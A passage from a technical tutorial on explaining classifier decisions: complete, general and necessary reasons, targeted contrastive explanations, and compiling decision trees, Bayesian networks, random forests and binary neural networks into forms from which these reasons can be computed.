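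Our earlier proof still guarantees that at least one violation changes the decision, because some patient who matches Lara only in having diabetes must get a "no". If every feature had two values, only one patient would fit this description. Here six do, and the proof does not show which of them get a "no".

A violation that doesn't change the decision still removes the guarantee. An underweight patient with diabetes and type B gets the same decision as Lara, but the two patients share only their diabetes, so they are not congruent.

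The weaker guarantee matters when necessary reasons are used to give advice. In an example from Darwiche and Ji, a college admissions classifier rejects an applicant, and one necessary reason is {medium grade average, failed essay}. If the applicant passes the essay, the classifier accepts them with a high grade average but still rejects them with a low one. Most people would guess that a higher grade average helps, but with blood types or postcodes it isn't obvious which new value would change the decision.

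Necessary reasons still provide a test for bias, because a decision counts as biased if changing only protected features can alter it.

### Quantifying one of several values

To compute the complete reason, we need a version of universal literal quantification for features with more than two values. Darwiche and Marquis suggested one, and Darwiche and Ji worked out its properties. If X has the values x₁, …, xₙ, then

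∀xᵢ·Δ = (Δ|xᵢ) ∧ ⋀_{j≠i} (xᵢ ∨ Δ|xⱼ)

where the large ∧ joins one condition for each of the other values. An instance that has xᵢ meets all of these conditions automatically and only needs to be in the class. An instance with any other value of X has to be in the class whatever value X takes.

We can try this on Lara's weight. Conditioning the class formula for "yes" on each value gives

- overweight: diabetes
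- normal weight: diabetes ∧ type A or B
- underweight: diabetes ∧ type A, B or AB

A patient who is not overweight has to meet all three conditions, and the one for normal weight is the strictest. The result is therefore

diabetes ∧ (overweight ∨ type A or B)

Next we quantify type A. A patient with another blood type must now satisfy the formula for all four types, including O, and only overweight patients do. This replaces "type A or B" with "type A" and gives the complete reason stated above. Quantifying diabetes doesn't change the result.

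### The general reason

Lara's complete reason cannot mention type B, because she does not have it. But someone like her with type B and normal weight would also get a "yes", and a fuller explanation of her diagnosis would include this. Ji and Darwiche therefore introduced the general reason in 2023. It is the weakest condition built with "and" and "or" that guarantees the decision and whose literals are all true of the instance, where a literal may be a set of values. The general reason can use "type A or B", which is true of Lara, while the complete reason can use only "type A".

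To compute the general reason, we replace ∀xᵢ·Δ with the simpler operation

(Δ|xᵢ) ∧ Δ

and apply it to all of the instance's characteristics. We met this formula earlier as a shorthand for ∀x·Δ with two-valued features. When X has more values, it is a weaker condition, because an instance has to be in the class with its own value of X and with xᵢ, but not with the remaining values. After we have done this for every feature, an instance satisfies the general reason exactly when it is in the class and stays there if we replace any selection of its values with those of the instance we are explaining.

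If the class formula is a CNF, both reasons again take only one pass:

| Literal in a clause | For the complete reason | For the general reason |
|---|---|---|
| includes the instance's value | reduce it to that value | keep it |
| does not include the instance's value | delete it | delete it |

A CNF for the answer "yes" is

diabetes ∧ (overweight ∨ type A, B or AB) ∧ (underweight or overweight ∨ type A or B)

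If we reduce each literal to Lara's own value, both longer clauses become overweight ∨ type A, and we get the complete reason. For the general reason we keep every literal, since all of them are true of her, so the general reason for her diagnosis is equivalent to the class formula. Nine of the 24 possible patients get a "yes" and satisfy the general reason, while six satisfy the complete reason. The other three are the patients we found above who violate {overweight, type A} but still get a "yes".

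The general reason is not always the whole class formula. Another patient in the tutorial, Rob, has diabetes and type A but is underweight. Deleting "overweight" from the middle clause, because it is false of him, gives

diabetes ∧ type A, B or AB ∧ (underweight or overweight ∨ type A or B)

This leaves out the overweight patient with diabetes and type O. That patient gets a "yes" but would get a "no" if their weight changed to Rob's.

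### General necessary reasons

A general necessary reason is a clause that meets four conditions:

- Each of its literals is true of the instance.
- Every way of violating it changes the decision, as long as the features it does not mention stay the same.
- No stronger clause meets these two conditions.
- No clause that mentions only some of the same features meets them either.

Ji and Darwiche prove that these clauses are the prime implicates of the general reason that are also minimal in the features they mention. "Prime" has a slightly broader meaning here than before, because we can strengthen a clause by removing a value from a literal as well as by dropping the whole literal.

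Lara has three general necessary reasons, which are the three clauses of the CNF:

| General necessary reason | Changes that violate it |
|---|---|
| diabetes | no diabetes |
| overweight, or type A, B or AB | underweight with type O; normal weight with type O |
| underweight or overweight, or type A or B | normal weight with type AB; normal weight with type O |

This table includes the three changes to weight and blood type that alter the decision and leaves out the three that don't. This is true in general. Any change that violates an ordinary necessary reason and alters the decision also violates a general necessary reason.

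We can recover the ordinary necessary reasons by reducing each literal to the instance's own value. Both of Lara's longer clauses then become {overweight, type A}. Ji and Darwiche prove that this always produces exactly the ordinary necessary reasons.

The reduction can hide large differences between classifiers. Ji and Darwiche compare two classifiers that both judge a patient named Susan to be susceptible to a disease. She is at least 55, is overweight and has type A. Her necessary reasons are the same for both decisions: {at least 55} and {overweight, type A}. For one classifier, the general necessary reasons about weight and blood type are the same as Lara's. For the other, there is only one:

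normal weight or overweight, or type A or O

Violating it means becoming underweight with type B or AB. Neither change would alter the other classifier's decision, and none of the three changes that alter that classifier's decision would alter this one's. The ordinary necessary reasons alone are not enough to distinguish the two classifiers.

### Why the features have to be minimal too

Every prime implicate of the complete reason is a necessary reason. When we use the general reason instead, we have to discard any prime implicate whose features include all the features of another prime implicate and at least one more, because violating it might not change the decision.

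Ji and Darwiche give an example with three features, each with the values 1, 2 and 3. The instance is x₁, y₁, z₁, and the classifier accepts it. It rejects nine of the 27 possible instances:

| Value kept from the original | Rejected combinations of the other two |
|---|---|
| x₁ | y₂z₃, y₃z₂, y₃z₃ |
| y₁ | x₂z₂, x₃z₂, x₃z₃ |
| z₁ | x₂y₂, x₂y₃, x₃y₂ |

An instance violates the clause x₁ ∨ y₁ ∨ z₁ only if all three features have changed, which can happen in eight ways. The classifier rejects none of these eight instances, because every rejected instance keeps one of the original values. The general reason still implies the clause, because it excludes any instance that becomes rejected when original values are restored, even if the classifier accepts the instance itself. This excludes all eight instances, since restoring y₁ produces a rejected instance when Z is z₂, and restoring x₁ does when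 Z is z₃.

The clause is also prime, so only the requirement that its set of features be minimal rules it out. The general reason has smaller prime implicates, such as one that involves only Y and Z, and violating these does lead to a rejection.

We can now prove that minimality is enough. Suppose we violate a prime implicate whose set of features is minimal, without changing any other feature, and the decision stays the same. The new instance fails the general reason but is still in the class, so restoring some of the original values must take it out of the class. The partly restored instance also fails the general reason, so it violates some prime implicate. All the literals of that prime implicate are true of the original instance, so it can mention only features that are still changed. These are only some of the features in the original clause, which contradicts the assumption that its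 set of features was minimal.

### Numeric features

A classifier's thresholds cut a numeric feature into intervals, each of which counts as one value. Darwiche reports random forests in which this produced variables with thousands of values. If a necessary reason contains two features with 1,000 intervals each, there are 998,001 ways to violate it, and we know only that at least one of them changes the decision.

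A small tree that Ji and Darwiche use shows how much general necessary reasons help. Its features are age and body mass index (BMI), and its answers are:

| | BMI below 25 | 25 to below 27 | 27 to below 30 | 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 18 | no | no | no | yes |
| 18 to 39 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 40 or over | no | yes | yes | yes |

For a patient aged 42 with a BMI of 28, the answer is "yes". Neither characteristic guarantees this alone, so the necessary reasons are {40 or over} and {BMI from 27 to below 30}. The BMI reason is not very useful. A BMI of 32 violates it without changing the answer, and so does a BMI of 26. The general necessary reasons are

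- aged 18 or over
- BMI of 25 or more

These are the thresholds that matter for this patient's classification. The answer would certainly change if their BMI fell below 25 and their age stayed the same, or if they were under 18 and their BMI stayed the same.

As before, the guarantee holds only if the other features stay the same. A ten-year-old with a BMI of 32 violates the age condition but still gets a "yes". The conjunctive counterfactual explanations of Ignatiev and colleagues account for this. The explanation for changing the age to under 18 must include BMI in its support, while the one for changing the BMI to below 25 has an empty support, because everyone with a BMI that low gets a "no". Each explanation gives only one set of new values, whereas a general necessary reason covers every combination of values that violates it.

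### What general necessary reasons leave out

Someone aged 30 with a BMI of 26 satisfies both general necessary reasons in the last example, but the answer for them is "no". The two conditions together are therefore weaker than the general reason, which is

(18 or over ∧ BMI of 27 or more) ∨ (40 or over ∧ BMI of 25 or more)

The missing condition is the clause "40 or over, or BMI of 27 or more". It is a prime implicate of the general reason, but the minimality requirement removes it because it mentions both features, while each of the other two clauses mentions only one.

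This removes some useful information. Counting by interval, there are four ways to violate the missing clause, and all of them change the answer. Three involve an age under 18 or a BMI below 25, either of which is enough alone. The fourth is an age of 30 with a BMI of 26. Both changes are needed, since the patient would still get a "yes" at 30 with a BMI of 28, or at 42 with a BMI of 26. A doctor who relied on the two general necessary reasons would miss this combination.

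Ordinary necessary reasons don't have this problem, because joining all of them with "and" gives back the complete reason. Lara's general necessary reasons don't have it either, since all three prime implicates of her general reason are minimal in their features. Ji and Darwiche conclude that the general reason may have uses beyond the explanations we derive from it. One could list all of its prime implicates instead, but would then have to test each change on the classifier, because some clauses might behave like x₁ ∨ y₁ ∨ z₁.

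Sufficient reasons also have a general form, which is a prime implicant of the general reason that is minimal in its features. Lara's are "diabetes and overweight" and "diabetes and type A or B". Together they are also not equivalent to the general reason, because neither covers an underweight patient with diabetes and type AB, whom the general reason does cover.

*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) uses a similar idea. It starts from an abductive explanation and enlarges each feature's set of allowed values as far as possible while still guaranteeing the decision. The result can depend on which feature's set is enlarged first. For the 42-year-old patient, starting with age gives "18 or over and BMI of 27 or more", and starting with BMI gives "40 or over and BMI of 25 or more". These are the patient's two general sufficient reasons.

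### Aiming for a particular class

When a classifier has more than two classes, each class has its own class formula, and we explain a decision with the formula for the chosen class. Violating a necessary reason in a suitable way still changes the decision, but not necessarily to the one we want. Darwiche imagines a bank that can approve a large loan, approve a small loan or decline. An applicant who has been offered a small loan wants to know how to get a large one, but violating a necessary reason in this way might lead to a refusal.

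The solution is to merge all the classes except the one we want. The applicant's small loan then counts as "no large loan", and the only way to leave the merged class is to get a large loan. For a target class c with class formula Δᶜ, the merged class has the formula ¬Δᶜ. We compute the complete or general reason from this formula as usual, and the resulting necessary reasons are called targeted contrastive explanations.

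Darwiche and Ji give an example with two binary features and three classes. The instance x₂, y₁ is in class c₂, and its necessary reasons are {x₂} and {y₁}. Changing x₂ to x₁ moves the instance to c₁, while changing y₁ to y₂ moves it to c₃. If we want the instance to be in c₃, we merge c₁ and c₂ and ask why it is not in c₃. The only necessary reason is now {y₁}, so y₁ is the characteristic to change.

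Merging also restores the duality between sufficient and necessary reasons. The duality fails if we combine ordinary sufficient reasons with targeted necessary ones, so both must refer to the same merged class. For example, the sufficient reason for c₂ is {x₂, y₁}, but {y₁} alone is sufficient for "not c₃". A sufficient reason for the merged class guarantees only that the instance stays out of c₃, so its class could still change from c₂ to c₁.

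Targeting a class can require larger changes. Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, describe a classifier that assigns patients to disease type 0, 1 or 2. One patient has high blood pressure, a positive CT scan and a normal heart rate, and the diagnosis is type 2. There are two general necessary reasons for it:

- low or high blood pressure
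- a positive scan, or a normal or high heart rate

Changing only the blood pressure, to normal, is enough to rule out type 2, but the new diagnosis is type 1. For type 0, we need the general necessary reasons for "not type 0":

| General necessary reason for "not type 0" | Changes that lead to type 0 |
|---|---|
| positive scan, or normal or high heart rate | negative scan and low heart rate |
| high blood pressure, or normal or high heart rate | low heart rate, with low or normal blood pressure |
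| low or high blood pressure, or positive scan | normal blood pressure and negative scan |

Each of these changes involves two of the three test results, and no single change leads to type 0.

The table also contains a change that the reasons for type 2 leave out. If the patient's heart rate and blood pressure were both low, the diagnosis would be type 0, but if only one were low, it would still be type 2. The clause for this change is also a prime implicate of the general reason for type 2, but the minimality requirement removes it because changing blood pressure alone can rule out type 2. Changing blood pressure alone cannot lead to type 0, so the clause stays in the list of reasons for "not type 0".

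## How is the complete reason obtained from a trained classifier?

A trained classifier is usually a tree, a set of probabilities or a set of weights rather than a class formula, so obtaining the complete reason takes two steps. We first turn the classifier into class formulas, and then quantify the instance's characteristics from the formula for its class. The second step is fast only if the formula has a suitable form, and for many models almost all of the work is producing a formula in that form.

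### Formulas that are easy to quantify

Universal literal quantification distributes over "and". It also distributes over "or" when the parts share no features, but not generally when they do. For example, x ∨ ¬x is always true, and it stays always true when x is quantified from the whole formula. Quantifying x from each part separately gives x and "false". Joining these with "or" gives x, which is too strong.

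A formula is or-decomposable if it has no negated subformulas and the parts joined by any "or" share no features. In such a formula, we can push the quantifier down through every "and" and "or" until it reaches single literals. With two-valued features, we then keep each literal that the instance satisfies and replace every other literal with "false". This takes one pass, so the time is proportional to the size of the formula.

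Every CNF is or-decomposable because a clause never contains the same feature twice, so our earlier rule for CNFs is a special case. An or-decomposable formula can be much shorter than any equivalent CNF, as with the 20 pairs joined by "or" in the 80-feature example.

Features with more than two values are no harder, because we can treat each literal as we did in the CNF for Lara's diagnosis.

### Decision trees and decision graphs

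A decision tree tests one feature at each node and has a class at each leaf. A decision graph is similar, but different branches can lead to the same node. To classify an instance, we start at the top and follow the branches that match its values.

The obvious way to write a class formula is to take one term for each path that ends in the class and join the terms with "or". These terms usually share features, so the formula is not or-decomposable, and for a graph it can be exponentially larger than the graph itself. Darwiche and Ji instead describe the paths to all the *other* classes and negate the result. This gives one requirement for each branch: either the instance does not take the branch, or it ends up in the class further down. If a node tests a yes-or-no feature X, its formula is

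(¬x ∨ formula of the "yes" branch) ∧ (x ∨ formula of the "no" branch)

If no path tests X twice, X does not appear in the formulas of the branches, so the whole formula is or-decomposable.

Now suppose we are explaining a decision about an instance that has x. Quantification deletes ¬x and leaves x in place. Doing this at every node gives a rule for writing down the complete reason directly from the graph:

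- The reason at a leaf is "true" if the leaf has the instance's class, and "false" otherwise.
- At a node that tests X, take the reason of the branch the instance follows. For each other branch, use "and" to add the formula (reason of that branch ∨ the instance's value of X).

The rule makes sense if we consider another instance that reaches the node. If it has the same value of X as the original instance, it follows the same branch and needs to satisfy only that branch's reason. If it has a different value, the complete reason cannot mention that value, so the instance must satisfy the reasons of all the branches.

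We can try the rule on Greg, who passed the exam, has applied before, has poor grades and has work experience. The class formula is e ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w), and the graph tests the features in the order E, F, G, W. Anyone who fails the exam is rejected at once, and anyone who passes and has applied before is admitted at once. First-time applicants get in with good grades, and those with poor grades get in only with work experience. We start from the bottom:

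| Node | Greg's value | Reason of Greg's branch | Reason of the other branch | Reason at the node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | w | true | false | true ∧ (false ∨ w) = w |
| G | ¬g | w | true | w ∧ (true ∨ ¬g) = w |
| F | ¬f | true | w | true ∧ (w ∨ ¬f) = ¬f ∨ w |
| E | e | ¬f ∨ w | false | (¬f ∨ w) ∧ (false ∨ e) = e ∧ (¬f ∨ w) |

The last row is Greg's complete reason, the same one we found before. The path ends at the test showing that Greg has applied before, so the classifier never tests his grades or work experience. An explanation read off this path would include {e, ¬f} but miss the other sufficient reason, {e, w}.

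The rule works for Luna's programme too, although its class formula is not monotone. A graph for it can test E and then F. Applicants who passed the exam need good grades or work experience if they are applying for the first time, and a rich hometown if they are not. Applicants who failed need all three. For Luna, the rule gives

r ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w) ∧ (e ∨ (g ∧ r ∧ w))

Multiplying out the last part gives e ∨ g, e ∨ r and e ∨ w. The clause e ∨ r is redundant because r implies it, and removing it leaves the complete reason Γ we have been using.

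The result is monotone because the rule adds only the instance's own literals. It is or-decomposable because the rule joins the value of X by "or" only to the reason of a branch that does not mention X. Its size is linear because the rule adds a fixed amount for each branch, provided we store each node's reason once and reuse it wherever branches meet.

Numeric features complicate this, because a tree may test them several times on one path. Darwiche and Ji show a tree for classifying iris flowers that tests petal width against 0.6, then 1.7, then 1.5. Their proof holds with repeated tests if each test divides only the values still possible at that point, a condition they call the weak test-once property. Trees with numeric thresholds have this property once we divide each numeric feature into intervals.

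The rule also needs an exception when a tree tests the same feature more than once. Suppose a tree tests whether a patient is under 18 and, if not, whether they are under 40. The lower test's branches then cover ages 18 to 39 and 40 or over, so neither matches a ten-year-old. When we explain a decision about that patient, we use "false" at the lower node instead of the patient's value. This loses nothing, because the upper node has already added "∨ under 18" to everything below it. It also keeps the formula or-decomposable, because age no longer appears on both sides of an "or".

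Darwiche and Ji used the rule on ten learned decision trees with up to 6,681 nodes and on five decision graphs compiled from Bayesian networks. They did not report how long the complete reasons took to compute, since the rule only copies the graph. A complete reason can still be large, because its size is linear in the size of the graph, and the largest decision graph had almost 3.7 million nodes with only 46 yes-or-no features.

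### The earlier circuit method

Darwiche and Hirth had already found a linear-time method in 2020. It works on a circuit, which is a formula that stores repeated parts only once. In the circuits they use, called Decision-DNNFs, parts joined by "and" share no features, and every "or" has the form

(x ∧ μ) ∨ (¬x ∧ ν)

where μ and ν are smaller circuits. Any decision graph with yes-or-no features and no repeated tests converts directly into such a circuit.

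The first step, consensus, adds μ ∧ ν to every "or" of the form (x ∧ μ) ∨ (¬x ∧ ν). This does not change which instances satisfy the circuit, because an instance that satisfies both μ and ν already satisfies the "or", whatever its value of x. The second step, filtering, replaces every literal that the instance being explained lacks with "false".

Greg's case shows why filtering alone is not enough. After simplifying the part below it, the circuit at the node for F is (f ∧ (g ∨ w)) ∨ ¬f. Filtering deletes the disjunct containing f and leaves ¬f, so the whole circuit becomes e ∧ ¬f. If the consensus step is applied first, it adds g ∨ w as another disjunct. Filtering then reduces this disjunct to w, and the result is e ∧ (¬f ∨ w).

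The two methods are closely related. If the instance has x, and μ′ and ν′ are what μ and ν become after both steps, the circuit method produces

(x ∧ μ′) ∨ (μ′ ∧ ν′)

This is equivalent to μ′ ∧ (x ∨ ν′), which the rule for decision graphs produces. Darwiche and Marquis showed in general that consensus followed by filtering carries out universal literal quantification. The newer form, from the decision graph rule, is more useful for later computations because it is or-decomposable, while the older one repeats μ′ on both sides of an "or".

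The circuit method applies to all Decision-DNNFs, not only decision graphs. However, nobody knows how to negate these circuits efficiently, so we need a separate circuit for each class. With a decision graph, we only relabel the leaves. Darwiche and Ji also cover sentential decision diagrams (SDDs), which branch on whole formulas instead of single features. SDDs are easy to negate and can be exponentially smaller than decision graphs that test features in a fixed order.

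### Bayesian network classifiers

Decision trees are already in a convenient form, but most other models need compiling, which means translating them into a formula or graph that makes the same decisions. The pregnancy classifier from the beginning is a naive Bayes classifier, the simplest type of Bayesian network classifier. It treats the test results as independent once we know whether the patient is pregnant. We could compile it by computing the probability of pregnancy for all 2ⁿ combinations of n test results, but Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, found a way to avoid most of this work.

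Before any tests, the classifier gives a probability of pregnancy of 0.87. Darwiche notes that any starting value in the range 0.684 to 0.970, called an equivalence interval, would lead to the same decisions for all eight combinations of test results.

Fixing some of the test results leaves a smaller naive Bayes classifier with a different starting probability. If test U is positive and test B is negative, the probability becomes 0.948. If U is negative and B is positive, it becomes 0.924. Only test S remains, and both values are in the same equivalence interval for the remaining classifier. Any given result of S therefore leads to the same decision in both cases, so the two branches of the decision graph can share a node. The algorithm fixes one feature at a time and reuses a node whenever the remaining classifier is equivalent to one it has already compiled.

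Sharing nodes does not always make a decision graph practical to build. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) proved that it is NP-hard to compile even a naive Bayes classifier into a decision graph with a fixed feature order. Such a graph makes it easy to count the instances in a class, and they showed that this count can be used to decide whether a set of numbers splits into two groups with equal sums, an NP-complete problem. For tree-shaped networks with n variables of b values each, they proved that the graph under construction has at most b^(3n/4) leaves. With 40 two-valued variables, this bound is about a billion, compared with a trillion combinations of values.

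Zhang and Darwiche compile networks of any structure and with any number of classes. Their algorithm also fixes features gradually, but it tries to settle the decision before it has fixed them all. Let u be the values fixed so far and v the values of the remaining features. Let s stand for the values of a set of network variables that separates the two groups, so that v depends on u and on the class only through s. Then for any two classes yᵢ and yⱼ,

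P(yᵢ, u, v) − P(yⱼ, u, v) = Σₛ [P(yᵢ, u, s) − P(yⱼ, u, s)] · P(v | s)

The factor P(v | s) is never negative. If the difference in square brackets is zero or negative for every s, then yᵢ cannot be more probable than yⱼ, whatever the remaining features are, so the algorithm can rule out yᵢ. If the difference is positive for every s and every other class, yᵢ must be the most probable class. Otherwise the algorithm fixes more features.

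In this way it builds a formula for the instances outside the class, in which parts joined by "and" share no features. Negating the formula swaps "and" with "or", so the class formula is or-decomposable.

Zhang and Darwiche tested the algorithm on 554 problems from five networks, with 13 to 30 features and a limit of four hours per problem. It solved 492, while the best earlier algorithm solved 166. They also compared the two on four hard problems from a network called andes, each with 22 features:

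| Class variable | Earlier algorithm | New algorithm | Earlier size (nodes) | New size (nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TK | 11,708 s | 12 s | 47 | 5 |
| CNBG | 24,374 s | 30 s | 2,893 | 2,453 |
| MDA | 26,614 s | 1,936 s | 5,454 | 2,894 |
| VKE | 27,495 s | 262 s | 2,107 | 1,725 |

The compiled formulas are small compared with the sets of instances they cover. The class formula for CNBG has 2,453 nodes and covers about 1.7 million of the 4.2 million possible instances.

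The improvement is large, but the experiments provide little evidence about classifiers with several classes, which the paper's title emphasises. All 554 problems have two classes, because the earlier algorithm cannot handle more. The only multi-class example is the disease classifier we saw earlier, which has 18 possible instances. The worst-case time also remains exponential in the compilation width, which depends on the network's structure and on how the features are arranged. For andes with all 22 features, this width averaged 27.7, compared with 40 for checking every instance by brute force.

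### Random forests

A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the class. Each tree has a simple class formula, but it is difficult to combine these into a formula for "at least half of the trees vote for this class".

A common solution is to add an auxiliary variable for each tree to record its vote, then give the resulting CNF to a reasoning program. Without auxiliary variables, a CNF for a majority vote needs exponential size. But Ji and Darwiche (2026) point out that an encoding with auxiliary variables is not a class formula, because it can be false for an instance in the class if those variables have the wrong values. We therefore cannot quantify the instance from it directly.

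They use a sorting network instead, which is a fixed arrangement of comparators that each take two inputs and output the larger, then the smaller. If the inputs are formulas and "true" counts as larger than "false", the larger of α and β is α ∨ β and the smaller is α ∧ β. After sorting, the k-th output is true exactly when at least k of the inputs are true.

Suppose there are three trees, whose formulas for admission are A, B and C. We can sort them with three comparators:

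1. Comparing A with B gives A ∨ B and A ∧ B.
2. Comparing A ∧ B with C gives (A ∧ B) ∨ C and A ∧ B ∧ C.
3. Comparing A ∨ B with (A ∧ B) ∨ C gives A ∨ B ∨ C and (A ∨ B) ∧ ((A ∧ B) ∨ C).

The middle output is (A ∨ B) ∧ ((A ∧ B) ∨ C), which is true exactly when at least two trees vote for admission.

With more than two classes, the number of votes for one class does not determine the winner. Four votes out of ten win against three and three, but lose against five and one. Ji and Darwiche therefore compare the classes in pairs. With n trees, class i has at least as many votes as class j exactly when the trees that vote for i and the trees that do not vote for j add up to at least n. A sorting network with 2n inputs can test this, and joining the results for all rivals with "and" gives the class formula. (Tied classes both count as winners, so an instance can belong to two classes. In the experiments,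 this happened for less than 1% of instances.)

Compiling these circuits for all the classes took at most 7.1 seconds on 19 datasets, with forests of 15 to 100 trees. With 1,000 trees, the slowest case took 324 seconds and produced 3.8 million nodes.

However, the circuits are generally not or-decomposable. In the example with three trees, (A ∧ B) ∨ C breaks the condition as soon as C tests a feature that A or B also tests. Ji and Darwiche solve this by sorting decision graphs instead of formulas. Each comparator now has to compute the "and" and the "or" of two graphs, keeping track of which feature values are still possible on each path so that the result has the weak test-once property. This is much more expensive, as these averages per class show:

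| Dataset | Features | Trees | Circuit nodes | Time | Decision graph nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 100 | 8,851 | 0.7 s | 119 | 3.9 s |
| ecoli | 7 | 50 | 7,248 | 0.6 s | 37,857 | 192 s |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 100 | 9,407 | 0.7 s | 293,176 | 2,228 s |
| wine-recog | 13 | 25 | 1,576 | 0.1 s | 2,560,011 | 3,155 s |
| waveform-21 | 21 | 9 | 551 | 0.1 s | 341,053 | 156 s |

The number of trees is a poor predictor of the difficulty. The 100 trees for the iris data reduce to a graph of about 119 nodes, because with only four features, the trees can differ in few ways. The nine trees for waveform-21 need a graph of 341,053 nodes.

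With several classes, the class formula can stay a collection of graphs joined by "and", because quantification distributes over "and". Explanations that target a particular class require the negated formula, so the graphs must be merged into one. Merging added between 0.1 and 125 seconds per class on seven datasets.

Ji and Darwiche used at least 50 trees for 12 of the 19 datasets and fewer for the rest. All trees had a maximum depth of 4, and no dataset had more than 34 features. Forests in practical use often have hundreds of much deeper trees. The paper gives no useful bound on the time needed for conversion to decision graphs, so it is hard to predict whether a given forest will compile. Methods that use auxiliary variables and a reasoning program can handle larger forests, but they usually compute one explanation at a time.

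### Binary neural networks

In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) compile neural networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose neurons use a step function. Each neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, so it is itself a yes-or-no classifier.

The earlier example from Huang and colleagues, which outputs 1 when at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1, is a neuron with three weights of 1 and a threshold of 2. To compile it, we read the inputs in order and keep track of the sum. The sum is 1 whether x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 or x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, so the output depends on x₃ in the same way in both cases and the two branches can share a node. This is the same idea as merging equivalent naive Bayes classifiers.

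If the weights and the threshold T are integers, the number of different sums is limited, so compiling a neuron with n inputs takes time proportional to at most nW, where W is |T| plus the absolute values of all the weights. Real-valued weights must first be multiplied by a constant and truncated to integers. The guarantees then apply to the truncated network, which could in principle make different decisions from the original.

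Connecting the compiled neurons gives a circuit for the whole network. Different neurons take the same inputs, so we still have to turn the circuit into a decision graph or an SDD before we can quantify it quickly. Darwiche reports that the approach has worked for networks with hundreds of inputs.

One of these networks distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in images of 16 × 16 pixels. It correctly classified an image of a zero, and one sufficient reason for the decision consists of three white pixels. The network classifies any image with these three white pixels as a zero, whatever the other 253 pixels are. By the duality between sufficient and necessary reasons, every necessary reason for this decision must contain at least one of the three. Shi and colleagues also found that two networks trained on the same digits could both be very accurate yet differ greatly in robustness.

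### Why compilation is the bottleneck

A classifier only has to be compiled once, and the resulting graph can be reused for many decisions. The thyroid forest took about 37 minutes per class to compile, but each complete reason then takes only one pass through the graph. Compiling the whole classifier may not be worth the time for someone who wants to explain a single decision.

A better choice of formula or graph cannot remove the difficulty altogether. Suppose we had a fast method that took any circuit with yes-or-no features and produced the complete reason for a decision as a monotone formula. We could then check whether that formula is always true by evaluating it on the one instance that differs from the original on every feature. The complete reason is always true exactly when the circuit puts every instance in the same class, so we could quickly determine whether any given circuit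 does this. That problem is as hard as satisfiability, for which no known algorithm is fast in every case.

The complete reason can still be easy to obtain for particular classifiers, such as decision trees and the iris forest. But none of the compilation methods above covers ordinary neural networks, whose neurons output real numbers instead of 0 or 1. We are still far from being able to write down the complete reason for large image classifiers, language models, or many forests with deep trees and many features, even though it exists for every decision they make.

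## How hard is it to list the necessary reasons?

The complete reason obtained from a classifier is a monotone formula, often with "and" and "or" nested several levels deep. To list the necessary reasons, we turn this formula into a CNF, working from the bottom up:

- A single literal is a CNF with one clause.
- To join two CNFs with "and", we put their clauses into one list.
- To join two CNFs with "or", we form every pair of clauses, one from each list, and merge each pair into a single clause.

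We then delete every clause that contains all the literals of another. Because the formula is monotone, the remaining clauses are the necessary reasons.

The difficulty is the number of clauses, because every "or" multiplies it. Joining a part with 100 clauses to a part with 200 produces 20,000. Sometimes the final list is just as long, as in the earlier example with 80 features and more than a million necessary reasons, and then no method can list them quickly. But the expansion can also be slow when the final list is short. Consider the complete reason

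((z₁ ∧ u₁) ∨ … ∨ (z₂₀ ∧ u₂₀)) ∧ z₁ ∧ u₁

The part in the outer brackets expands to 2²⁰ clauses. Each contains z₁ or u₁, so they are all redundant, and the only necessary reasons are {z₁} and {u₁}.

A fair standard for a listing method accounts for the length of the list. A method runs in output-polynomial time if its running time is at most a polynomial in the combined size of the input and output. The example shows that plain expansion does not always meet this standard.

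General necessary reasons need an extra step, because the general reason can contain different sets of values for the same feature. Expanding it might produce both "overweight, or type A or B" and "overweight, or type A or AB". Together these imply "overweight, or type A", which is stronger than either but missing from the expansion. Ji and Darwiche extended resolution to features with several values. Their rule takes two clauses with different sets of values for one feature, where neither set contains the other. It replaces the two sets with their overlap and adds the remaining literals of both clauses. We apply the rule until it yields no new clauses. After each step we can delete redundant clauses and those whose sets of features are not minimal.

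### Why decision trees have few necessary reasons

For a decision tree, the expansion never multiplies clauses, because the rule for writing down a tree's complete reason uses "or" only to join the reason of a branch to a single literal. This adds the literal to each of the branch's clauses but creates no new ones. A leaf with the instance's class contributes "true", which has no clauses, while a leaf with any other class contributes "false", a single empty clause that gains literals on the way up the tree. Each leaf of another class therefore produces one clause, and some of these clauses may be redundant. Darwiche and Ji conclude that a decision has at most as many necessary reasons as the tree has leaves with a different class.

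The clause for a leaf consists of the instance's characteristics that conflict with the path to that leaf, so it lists what would have to change for the instance to end up there. We can read these clauses directly from a tree for Luna's programme. The tree tests the exam first. For applicants who passed, it then tests whether they are applying for the first time, and for those who failed, it tests grades, hometown and work experience in turn. Five of its leaves are rejections:

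| Path to the rejection | Luna's characteristics that conflict with it |
|---|---|
| passed the exam, first application, poor grades, no work experience | ¬f, g, w |
| passed the exam, applied before, hometown not rich | r |
| failed the exam, poor grades | e, g |
| failed the exam, good grades, hometown not rich | e, r |
| failed the exam, good grades, rich hometown, no work experience | e, w |

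The set {e, r} is redundant because it contains {r}. The other four are Luna's necessary reasons.

In a decision graph, many paths can lead to the same leaf, and each path may need a different set of changes. The number of leaves therefore doesn't limit the number of necessary reasons.

A decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons even when the tree is small. Suppose a tree has 20 stages. At stage i it tests a feature sᵢ and moves to the next stage if sᵢ is true. If sᵢ is false, it tests xᵢ, accepting the instance if xᵢ is true and rejecting it otherwise. The tree accepts any instance that passes all 20 stages. It has 40 tests and 20 leaves that reject.

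When all 40 features are true, the path to the rejection at stage i conflicts with the instance on sᵢ and xᵢ, so the necessary reasons are the 20 pairs {sᵢ, xᵢ}. The complete reason has the same form as the earlier example with 20 clauses, so this decision also has more than a million sufficient reasons.

### Finding only the shortest necessary reasons

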